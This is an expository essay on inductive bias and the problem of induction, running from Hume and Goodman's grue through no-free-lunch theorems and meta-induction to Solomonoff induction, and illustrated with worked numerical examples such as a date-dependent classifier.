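# Inductive bias and the uniformity of nature: what learned systems assume when they extrapolate, and whether it can be checked

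## The uniformity of nature, the grue problem, and what an inductive bias is

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the training data equally well. The learner may be a person, a statistical formula or a computer program. It has seen a finite number of examples and has to give answers about new cases, but the examples alone do not determine those answers. Philosophers have long called this gap the problem of induction. The uniformity of nature, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the relevant respects, would close it. Machine learning has the same problem, because engineers train a system on past examples and then use it on new ones. For most current systems, nobody has written down what the system assumes about the new cases, and how much anyone can find out beforehand is an open question.

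### Hume's argument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume published the argument in 1739 and a shorter version, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, in 1748. The shorter version uses everyday examples such as bread. Someone has often eaten bread of a certain colour and consistency, and it has nourished him. When he sees another loaf that looks the same, he expects it to nourish him too. He can sense the loaf's colour and weight, but not whatever it is in bread that feeds a body. So the step from "this has always nourished me" to "the next one will" needs a further premise, roughly that things that look alike will continue to have similar effects.

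Hume considers two kinds of reasoning that could support that premise, demonstrative reasoning and reasoning from experience. Demonstrative reasoning, as in geometry, proves a conclusion by showing that its denial is a contradiction. It cannot prove uniformity, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature without contradiction. Hume imagines a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in all other respects, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. The obvious argument from experience, that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, is itself an inference from the observed to the unobserved. It therefore uses the premise it was meant to establish, which Hume calls "going in a circle".

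Henderson's encyclopedia article *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs Hume's argument from eight numbered premises, which makes it easier to see where people disagree with it. The last premise leads from "there is no chain of reasoning behind the inference" to "the inference is not justified". Some recent commentators think Hume never took that step. They read him as explaining where our expectations come from (custom, or habit), not judging whether they are justified. Other philosophers accept that no proof can show that the next loaf of bread will nourish, and look for a proof that it very probably will. Statistical guarantees in machine learning have this second form, so it matters what such a proof has to assume. Some also doubt that all inductions rely on a single principle of uniformity. As Henderson notes, the first half of Hume's dilemma does not need one, since this particular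 loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction, and some problem of circularity may well remain in the second half without one.

Hume also saw that people draw conclusions from some resemblances but not others. He remarks that eggs look as alike as anything does, yet no one expects all of them to taste the same.

### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much depends on that selectivity in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given some future date t, an object is grue if and only if either someone observes it before t and it is green, or no one observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so each one is evidence for both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds that no one observes before t, which are green under the first and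 blue under the second. The second hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour, because those unobserved emeralds would have been blue all along.

Both hypotheses are claims of uniformity. A person who expects blue emeralds after t can insist that emeralds will still be grue, as they have always been. "Nature is uniform" rules out neither expectation, and it rules out nothing until someone states the respects in which nature is uniform. Ordinary cases show this too. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have reason to expect the next piece to conduct it, but if every man in a room so far is a third son, we have no reason to expect the next man through the door to be one.

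Goodman answered the objection that grue is a trick because its definition mentions a date. He added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone brought up on grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention a date. Goodman's own solution was that green is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. W. V. Quine appealed to natural kinds, groupings that reflect real likenesses between things. Richard Swinburne pointed out that one can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. Many people would instead say that green is simpler, but simplicity depends on the language in which one measures it. Each of these proposals relies on something besides the observed emeralds,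 and this point also applies to machines.

Take an image classifier, a program that receives a picture and outputs a label. Classifier f labels pictures "cat" or "dog". Classifier g also reads the date on which the camera took the picture:

- g(x) = f(x), if the date of picture x is before t;
- g(x) = the other label, if the date of picture x is t or later.

On pictures from before t, f and g output the same labels, so they make the same mistakes and get the same score on any set of those pictures, however large. From t onwards they disagree on every picture, and since there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right each time. If f remains 99% accurate, g's accuracy drops to 1%.

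No data from before t can prove whether cats will go on looking like cats after t, but how a given program will behave after t is easier to check. Someone who suspects that the program depends on the date can change the date on an old picture, run the program and see whether the label flips. This works because g contains a single readable condition and the tester thought of it. A system that has learned from examples could depend on any property that happened not to vary among the training pictures, such as the type of camera sensor, and there is no list of such properties to work through.

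The philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to try to refute theories instead of justifying them does not help much here. Both classifiers survive every attempt to refute them before t, and somebody still has to decide which one to install. According to *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020), an essay adapted from a doctoral thesis on machine learning, Popper's scheme may be useful for judging a trained system, but it does not cover the training, which is itself an inductive inference.

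### Mitchell's definition, and two forms of bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the machine-learning version of this point in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He used "bias" to mean "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than fit with the training examples. The term does not imply prejudice or error. Mitchell argued that a learner with no bias would be nearly useless, because it would do no better on new cases than a program that stores the training examples and looks them up.

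Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, give the example of a learner that has to find out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If it prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. If it uses shape alone, it concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit both blocks, but the first wrongly predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put. Nothing in the two training examples favoured the better rule, which came from the choice of features.

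A bias can rule out hypotheses or rank those that remain. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a page of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, uses a program that predicts whether a user will read an article from four yes-or-no properties, such as whether the article is about crime. The four properties allow 16 combinations, and the program has seen five. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules, of which 2¹¹ = 2,048 agree with the five observations. For each unseen combination, half of those 2,048 rules predict "reads" and half "does not read", so a learner that admits them all without ranking them has no basis for choosing either prediction.

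If the learner is restricted to conjunctions, rules of the form "this property present and that one absent", it has only 81 rules to consider (each property is required, forbidden or ignored), plus the rule that is never satisfied. Five observations can then be enough to determine its predictions for combinations it has never seen. Limiting the permitted rules in this way is called a restriction bias. The true rule may lie outside the permitted set, however, and then a single further observation can leave the learner with no hypothesis.

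A preference bias favours some hypotheses over others without excluding any. The textbook's example is the decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Decision trees can represent every one of the 65,536 rules, but the learning method favours small trees over large ones. Gordon and desJardins similarly distinguish representational bias, which fixes the set of available hypotheses, from procedural bias, which fixes the order in which the learner searches them. A badly chosen restriction may be detected because no available hypothesis fits the training data. But when no hypothesis is excluded, the learner can always find one that fits, so a perfect fit doesn't show that its preference was right.

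Mitchell's idea also has a stricter form. Let D be the training data, x a new case and L(x, D) the learner's answer about x after training on D. The inductive bias is a smallest set of assumptions B such that, for every new case x, L(x, D) follows deductively from B, D and x. If the program restricted to conjunctions answers only when all its surviving hypotheses agree, B is the single assumption that the true rule is a conjunction. Given that assumption, every prediction the program makes is a valid deduction from the data and the new case. B is the premise Hume was asking for, limited to one learner and one task, and it is much more definite than "nature is uniform".

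### How a neural network learns

B is much harder to write down for neural networks because of how they learn. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. In a network that labels pictures, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores for the possible labels.

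A network's adjustable numbers are called its weights, and large networks have billions of them. The same network with different weights computes a different function, so learning means finding good weights.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. It falls as the network scores the correct labels higher relative to the wrong ones.

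The loss is usually lowered by gradient descent, which starts from random weights. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss; the list of these slopes is the gradient. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L here is the loss, ∇L(w) is the gradient and η is a small step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. The formula contains no term for inputs outside the training set, so what the network does with those inputs is a by-product of lowering the loss on the training examples.

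The standard check is a held-out test. Engineers set aside some of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. Often they set aside a further portion, the validation set, for decisions such as when to stop training. *Inductive Bias*, a set of lecture slides from Brigham Young University, lists a separate test set as still necessary for predicting future accuracy. A score that was used to select a model tends to overstate that model's accuracy. Usually all the portions are random samples of one collection. If the whole collection predates t, then so does the test set, and classifier g passes with the same score as f.

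Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large general dataset. It often needs no human labels, as when engineers hide part of a text and train the network to predict it from the rest. Fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model, usually on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose. It starts from the pretrained weights, so the model already has whatever preferences pretraining produced.

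Neural networks' inductive bias consists mostly of preferences among functions, with few restrictions on which functions they can represent. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* notes that a large enough network can in principle approximate any continuous function. Some of the preferences are deliberate. Convolutional layers, common in image systems, apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. Engineers may also penalize large weights or stop training early. The other preferences come from the training procedure, and no one explicitly chose them.

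### Three assumptions inside "uniformity"

When someone trusts a trained system on new inputs, "the future will be like the past" can mean at least three things. The same-distribution assumption is that deployment inputs come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training inputs. The same-rule assumption is that the relation between input and correct output stays the same in deployment, even if the inputs change. The simple-rule assumption is that the correct rule is simple according to the learner's own ranking of rules.

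A passenger who guesses taxi fares relies on all three. She has taken a dozen rides in town, none longer than 8 km, and the fares fit a fixed charge plus a constant amount per kilometre.

Suppose she starts taking 40 km rides to the airport, while the tariff is unchanged and really is a straight line. Only the same-distribution assumption has failed, and she does fairly well because a straight line is still the right rule. An error of 10 cents in her estimate of the price per kilometre, which put her predictions off by at most 80 cents in town, now puts them off by 4 euros.

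Suppose instead that her rides stay the same and the council raises the price per kilometre overnight. The new tariff is as simple as the old one, so only the same-rule assumption has failed. Every guess is now too low, and she could not have foreseen this from any amount of data collected before the change.

In the last case, neither the rides nor the tariff changes, but the tariff was never a straight line. The company charges by an irregular map of zones, and her dozen rides happened to fit a straight line. The simple-rule assumption has failed, and her next ride across a zone boundary costs more than she expects. More rides of the same kind would help here, because they would eventually include such crossings.

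The three assumptions are less separate than the taxi example suggests. Whether the rule "stays the same" depends on what counts as input. If the date is part of the input, the tariff before and after the council's decision is one unchanging rule with a jump in it, just as grue is one unchanging colour word. The same-rule assumption then holds trivially, and extrapolation depends entirely on the other two, because dates after the jump never occurred in training and the learner has to guess that there is no jump.

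### What i.i.d. sampling assumes

Statisticians usually state their version of uniformity as the condition that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Each example pairs an input x with its correct output y, and the probability of a pair factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). If the distribution of pairs is fixed, both factors are fixed. A fixed P(x) is the same-distribution assumption, and a fixed P(y | x) is the same-rule assumption. Assuming that examples are i.i.d. across training and deployment therefore includes both assumptions, as well as independence.

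The i.i.d. assumption is much stronger than what Hume's diner needs, which is only that similar bread will nourish him again. I.i.d. sampling also requires the loaves to keep arriving in the same proportions of white to rye, fresh to stale, and every other mix of properties, with no loaf affecting the next. Real data often break this assumption. Ten thousand frames from one video contain far less information than ten thousand separate pictures, and the mix of pictures shifts as people buy new cameras.

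The i.i.d. assumption is strong, but it makes a real proof possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, applies to a finished classifier tested on n held-out examples that are i.i.d. The probability that the classifier's measured error rate differs from its true error rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), which is about 0.0007 for 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points. The second group of Hume's critics wanted this kind of argument, a demonstration that something is very probably so. The demonstration is sound, but its premise is a matter of fact about data that do not exist yet. We can check whether earlier and later batches of past data look alike, but concluding that the next batch will look like them too repeats the inference Hume questioned.

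Classifiers f and g pass the same test and receive the same guarantee. If deployment pictures come from the same distribution as the test pictures, they are all dated before t, and f and g always give the same output. The i.i.d. assumption therefore gives no reason to prefer f to g, because it excludes the pictures on which they would differ.

Even in such a world, the system needs the simple-rule assumption. Almost every picture in deployment is new to it. A held-out test measures how well the learned rule works on such pictures, but the test doesn't help produce the rule. That takes a preference for some rules over others, and the no-free-lunch theorems prove that no preference does better than any other across all the rules that might have been true.

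## Proofs that data alone favour no generalisation

The no-free-lunch theorems turn Hume's gap between observed and unobserved cases into arithmetic. The simplest version needs only counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the correct rule is a function that gives each input one label. A learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs, with m smaller than n. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state two facts about this situation:

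- exactly k^(n−m) functions agree with all m observations;
- at any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each of the k labels.

To prove the first claim, we count the functions that fit the data. The data determine the labels of the m observed inputs, and each of the other n−m inputs can take any of the k labels independently, so k^(n−m) functions fit. To prove the second, we choose a label for one unseen input. The other n−m−1 unseen inputs can then be labelled in k^(n−m−1) ways, whichever label we chose.

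So any prediction a learner makes at an unseen input is correct for one in k of the functions that fit its data, which is no better than a random guess. A cleverer method cannot improve on this, because all those functions produce the same training data.

### Nineteen points

Ebtekar and colleagues consider a case in which the inputs and labels are both the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, so 18 + 1 = 0. The learner observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). The observations fit 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible answers agrees with 19^15 of them, about 15 quintillion.

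Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0 at x = 0. A rival is f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11). The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the data just as well, but f₂(0) = −352. Like the grue hypothesis, f₂ matches every observation and differs elsewhere, but its definition doesn't mention a date.

Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, because a function from a small class is less likely to fit the data by luck. This helps only partly, because equally small classes can give different predictions. Polynomials up to the third degree form a fairly large class, with 19⁴ = 130,321 members. Nineteen of them fit the three observations, and at 0 those nineteen take each value from 0 to 18 exactly once, so this class gives no guidance about f(0). Straight lines, a₁x + a₀, form a class of only 361, and the only one that fits is f₁, which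 gives f(0) = 0. The functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also number 361, and the only one that fits is f₂, which gives f(0) = 9.

The second class is rigged, because Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from f₂. But anyone who finds straight lines more natural had that preference before seeing the data. "Try low degrees first" does not work as a general rule either. The function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

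A Bayesian statistician, who assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on the data, does no better if she starts with equal probabilities for all 19^19 functions. After the three observations, she still gives each value of f(0) a probability of 1/19. Another statistician might draw functions at random from those that fit the observations, test each on three further points, and stop at the first perfect score. Each draw passes with probability 1 in 6,859, so he will eventually find one that does. It will be correct at six points, but its values at the other 13 will be as random as before. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to its score, because the inequality requires a function chosen before the test, and he used the test to choose this one.

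### Past problems do not supply the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to answer the defence that straight lines have worked before. Suppose a learner faces N problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k labels, and suppose generously that it sees the whole function at the end of each problem. If each of the k^n possible functions is numbered, the series of problems is itself a function from positions in the series to these numbers. The counting result therefore applies to it, with N in place of n and k^n in place of k. After m problems, the series can continue in k^((N−m)n) ways, and each of the k^n functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

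Suppose someone has met a hundred problems on the 19 points and the answer was a straight line every time. The next function can still be any of 19^19, about 2 × 10²⁴, and the number of possible continuations is the same for each. Meta-learning, in which a system learns a bias from earlier problems, often works, but it assumes that the next problem resembles the earlier ones, and the earlier ones cannot establish that. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues informally for the same conclusion about statistical frameworks, on the grounds that any procedure for deciding whether a framework suits a problem must itself be chosen.

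Evolution shaped our own preferences and presumably began with none, but selecting creatures that fitted the past need not make them any better at new inputs. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature in an infinite population computes a fixed function on the 19 points. Every day brings one input x, and only the creatures that answer x survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors are correct on those three. But if the first generation contained every function in equal numbers, a new input on the fourth day kills 18 out of 19 survivors, the same proportion as on the first day.

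The result changes if some functions were more common than others in the first generation. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was the case because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which made the functions that simple circuits compute more common. Selection could then favour creatures that also did well on new inputs. This is a plausible account of where our biases come from, but it starts with a bias in chemistry that selection did not create.

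### Wolpert's theorems and the uniform average

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems for learning from examples in 1996. They concern error on inputs outside the training set, because a program could get the training inputs right just by storing the examples. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) restates the theorem that the sum Σ P(C | f, m), taken over all target functions f, is the same for every learning algorithm, provided that the measure of error treats all wrong labels alike. Here C is the error outside the training set and m is the number of training examples. An algorithm that does better than chance on some targets therefore has to do correspondingly worse on others.

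A small example shows how the gains and losses cancel. With four inputs and two labels, there are 16 possible targets. The learner sees the labels of three inputs, chosen at random, and predicts the label of the fourth. The majority rule predicts whichever label was more common among the three, and the minority rule predicts the other one.

| Labels in the target | Number of targets | Majority rule correct | Minority rule correct |
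|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Three of one, one of the other | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| Two of each | 6 | 0% | 100% |

The majority rule beats a coin toss on ten of the 16 targets. The other six have evenly split labels, so the missing label is always the one that is rarer among the three seen, and the rule always gets it wrong. Over all 16 targets, the majority and minority rules both average 50% accuracy.

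The same theorem applies to methods of choosing between algorithms. In cross-validation, a scientist trains each candidate algorithm on part of the data, tests it on the rest and keeps the one with the fewest errors. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a second scientist who keeps the one with the most errors. Across all possible targets, the two scientists perform equally well on average. Since nobody would choose the second scientist's method, Wolpert infers that our trust in cross-validation rests on an assumption about which targets are likely, which no one has managed to state formally.

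All these sums give every target the same weight. Treating that weighting as a description of the world means assuming that every possible value of an unseen label is equally likely, whatever has been observed, so it is unsurprising that all learners tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

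Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms and denies assuming that real targets are uniformly distributed. He points out that an uneven distribution is not enough to justify preferring a particular algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how closely its inductive bias matches the actual distribution, so its defender has to say how that distribution is uneven. He also shows that the algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of targets.

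Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this second average makes the uniform assumption again, this time about distributions. In his example, a single event has two outcomes, so a distribution is one number p, the probability of the first outcome. If every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average p is 1/2, and the two outcomes are again equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and ask why there should be a probability distribution over possible worlds at all.

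These objections challenge the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good, but they don't affect the counting result, because it contains no probabilities. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker theorem that doesn't use the uniform average: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. The other algorithm can be one that always outputs the true function for that situation. This theorem shows that every learner has a bias and that the bias will sometimes be wrong. Some biases may still suit our world better than others, and philosophers have proposed several ways to justify a choice among them.

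### Justifying an algorithm relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies, such as a set of candidate rules. We can then ask how well the algorithm does with a given model, and treat the choice of model as a separate question.

Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training examples. If the model F is a finite set of candidates and the n examples are i.i.d., the expected error rate of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best candidate in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. An algorithm that picks the candidate with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst candidate in F. Anyone who thinks F contains a good candidate therefore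 has a reason to prefer the first algorithm to the second.

This is compatible with Wolpert's tie. When there are two labels and far more inputs than examples, on nearly all the targets he averages over, every candidate in a modest class is wrong about half the time. The best and worst candidates then hardly differ, so it matters little which one an algorithm approaches.

The guarantee supports the algorithm but not the model. It would apply equally to someone who fits straight lines to the 19 points and to someone who fits cubics beginning x³ − 4x². Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede this, and also that the i.i.d. assumption needs support. They think the search for that support soon leads out of machine learning and back to the general problem of induction.

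This defence works poorly for neural networks, because the bound is useful only when the model is small compared with the data. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. Counting each setting as a candidate gives a bound of about 3.3 for a million examples, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that separating method from model is much more contentious in deep learning. Much of a network's bias comes from the training procedure, so that bias is not part of any model the user supplies.

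### Norton's local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of science, denies that there are universal rules of induction. According to his material theory of induction, proposed in 2003, facts about the subject matter justify each inference. Generalising about copper relies on the fact that samples of a metal share their electrical properties, but no comparable fact connects the third sons in a room. For the 19 points, f₁ would be a sensible guess if the labels were readings from an accurate scale, but no guess would be sensible if they came from a table of random numbers.

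Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, supports this local view. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother.

However, we also know the local facts through induction. The claim that samples of a metal share their electrical properties is a generalisation from samples, so it needs a further fact to justify it, and that fact needs another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Norton can escape this regress. Samir Okasha finds it less troubling than Hume's circle, because at each stage we rely on something specific that we could investigate, rather than on one enormous assumption that no one can test. This is a real advantage in practice. If someone says that a classifier will keep working because cats' looks do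 not depend on the date of the photograph, biologists can say whether that is true. But the meta-level theorem still applies to whatever we learned from past cases, so the local facts improve our premises but do not give induction a foundation.

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, apply Norton's material theory to neural networks. They rely on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a much smaller one that would reach similar accuracy if trained alone. Removing the superfluous connections adapts a general-purpose architecture to one domain. They argue that the justification for the network's generalisations then rests on facts in the training data, and no longer on a general principle such as "prefer simple models". They restrict the argument to i.i.d. samples from a fixed distribution because,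 they say, the local facts become unstable once the distribution changes, and the material theory can't then supply the justification. Even for i.i.d. samples, a user can't learn from their argument which facts a particular network relies on.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Spelda and Stritecky would turn at that point to Gerhard Schurz, whose proposal makes no assumption about how the data arise. Schurz tries to prove that a certain way of using induction will do nearly as well as any other method available to us, without trying to prove that induction will succeed.

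Suppose N methods each predict the next event, round after round. They may include scientific models, random guessers and a clairvoyant. Schurz's meta-inductivist sees their predictions and past results, and predicts a weighted average of the predictions. The simpler strategy of copying whichever method has been best so far can fail badly. If two methods take turns at being right, each is right in half the rounds, but someone who always copies the current leader (and the first method in a tie) can be wrong in every round.

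The weights avoid this by changing gradually. *MetaCURL* (2024) sets out the rule and its guarantee, which come from earlier work on prediction with expert advice. A method whose losses so far add up to Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where η is a small positive number. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and the loss function must be convex, which means that the loss of an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses.

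The proof follows the total weight W. It starts at N, since every method begins with a weight of 1. If the best method's total loss after T rounds is L*, its own weight is then e^(−ηL*), so W is at least that large. A lemma of Hoeffding's shows that in a round where the mixture's loss is ℓ, W falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. If L is the mixture's total loss, then

e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + Tη²/8), and therefore L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

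With η = √(8 ln N / T), the right-hand side equals √((T/2) ln N), which is √(ln N / 2T) per round. For 100 methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.015. This choice of η requires knowing T beforehand. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a per-round bound of √(ln N / T) that does not require knowing T, which is about 0.021 in the same example. Both bounds hold for every possible sequence of events, including one an opponent designs to defeat the mixture.

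Schurz builds a justification of ordinary induction on this in two steps. First, the case for using the weighted mixture is purely mathematical. Second, inductive methods have had better records than their rivals, so the mixture now gives them most of the weight. He holds that this use of past success is not circular, because the rule of following past success has an independent proof.

Wolpert accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. Averaged over all sequences of two equally weighted outcomes, the mixture is right half the time, as is every other method. The guarantee compares it with other methods on the same sequence, and Wolpert argues that under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory, such comparisons give no reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Schurz replies that the uniform average assigns probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which the mixture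 beats inferior methods in the long run. This set is uncountable, and he sees no reason to exclude it in advance. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the sequence we face is in that set.

The more serious limitation is that the guarantee is relative to the pool of methods. If the best of the 100 methods is wrong half the time, the theorem guarantees only that the mixture's average loss will be at most about 0.515. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that Schurz's argument needs a guarantee for a pool that expands, as the pool of scientific methods does. Schurz has proved one for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially, which is possible because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm, but it still doesn't prevent large losses while every method in the pool is bad.

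The mixture also adjusts only after making mistakes. The two cat-and-dog classifiers, one ordinary and one that swaps its labels from date t onwards, have identical records before t, so they enter the new period with equal weights. If η is set for 10,000 pictures and cats look as they always have, the swapped classifier's share of the weight falls to 1% after about 200 pictures, and the bound limits the mixture's excess loss to 59 over the whole run. This requires someone to supply the correct label after each picture. It doesn't help a person who must choose between the two classifiers before t and can't change the choice later.

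Ebtekar and colleagues adopt Schurz's restriction to accessible methods and count a method as more accessible if it takes fewer symbols to specify, given the information we already have. On that measure, the restriction becomes a preference for short programs, which is the idea behind Solomonoff induction.

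## Attempts to justify a preference for simple hypotheses

The preference for short programs is a recent form of an old idea. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace it to two conflicting maxims. Around 300 BC, the Greek philosopher Epicurus held that we should never discard a theory consistent with the observations. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest of these theories, a principle now known as Occam's razor.

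Ockham's maxim can replace the premise that Hume was looking for, even though it doesn't mention the future. "Bread nourishes" and "bread nourishes until next Tuesday" both fit every loaf eaten so far, but the second needs an extra clause. Anyone who prefers the simpler hypothesis therefore expects bread to go on nourishing people, without separately assuming that nature is uniform. The preference also seems to settle which resemblances matter, because "green" looks simpler than "grue". But defending the preference still requires a definition of simplicity and a reason to expect simple hypotheses to be right.

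In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined the two maxims in one formula. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, as Epicurus wanted, but gives simpler ones more weight. Rathmanner and Hutter think it arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference.

### A weighted mixture of programs

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits, and most other prediction problems can be converted into this form. A predictor ν assigns a probability to each possible next bit, given the bits so far. The product of the probabilities it gave to the bits that actually came is ν(x), its probability for the whole sequence x. Its loss is L(ν, x) = log₂(1/ν(x)), measured in bits. A predictor that always assigns 50% loses one bit per round. Assigning 99% to the correct bit loses 0.014 bits, and assigning it 1% loses 6.6 bits.

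Suppose we have many predictors νᵢ and give each a positive weight wᵢ, with a total of at most 1. The mixture is ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x). No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of predictor i. A predictor with a weight of 1/1,024 can beat the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, even over a billion rounds and with an opponent choosing the sequence. Unlike the bound for Schurz's mixture of forecasting methods, this one doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because logarithmic loss penalizes hedging less.

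Solomonoff's mixture includes every possible computer program as a predictor and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. Since log₂(1/2^(−ℓ)) = ℓ, the mixture's regret against any program is at most the program's length in bits. Over a million rounds, a program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, can therefore beat the mixture by at most 0.008 bits per round on average. Choosing each bit of a program by tossing a coin produces the same weights, so the mixture M(x) is the probability that a computer running such a random program prints something that begins with x.

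This gives us a reason to prefer the ordinary cat-and-dog classifier f to g, which swaps its labels from date t onwards. If g's extra condition takes 40 bits to write, g starts with about a trillionth of f's weight. Pictures from before t leave that ratio unchanged, because f and g make the same predictions about them. So on date t a mixture of the two still relies almost entirely on f. If cats and dogs do swap appearances at t, and each classifier gives 99% to its preferred label, g's weight overtakes f's after seven pictures.

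### Why nobody can run it

To compute M(x), we would have to know which programs eventually print x. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish programs that run for a very long time before printing anything from those that never print anything. We could run all programs in parallel and add to our estimate of M(x) whenever another one prints x. The estimate would approach the true value from below, but we would never know how close it was. One approximation gives each n-bit beginning of a program a share 2^(−n) of the computing time, so a 100-bit program would run about 10³⁰ times slower than it does alone.

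The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that better engineering cannot remove the problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. The predictor then loses at least one bit in every round, but a slightly longer program can predict the sequence perfectly by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of its prediction. We could add that program to the mixture, but the same construction would then work against the enlarged mixture. No computable predictor can therefore match Solomonoff's in keeping its regret bounded against every computable rival.

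### A language in which grue is shorter than green

Program length also depends on the programming language. For example, two tiny languages could describe the colour of emeralds, each using three symbols of two bits each. Both include "switch", where "switch a b" means a for emeralds observed before t and b for all others. The first also has "green" and "blue", and the second has "grue" and "bleen".

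| Hypothesis | Green–blue language | Grue–bleen language |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green (2 bits) | switch grue bleen (6 bits) |
| All emeralds are grue | switch green blue (6 bits) | grue (2 bits) |

If each additional bit halves a hypothesis's weight, a speaker of the first language considers green 16 times as likely as grue, and a speaker of the second assigns the reverse odds. Every emerald observed before t is equally probable under both hypotheses, so examining a million emeralds together before t would leave both speakers' odds unchanged.

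The usual reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other by using an interpreter, a program that translates one language into another. A program's lengths in two languages therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, and so do the total losses of the two mixtures. This difference is small over a long sequence. But the dispute about grue concerns a single prediction at time t, and in the example a difference of four bits was enough to reverse that prediction.

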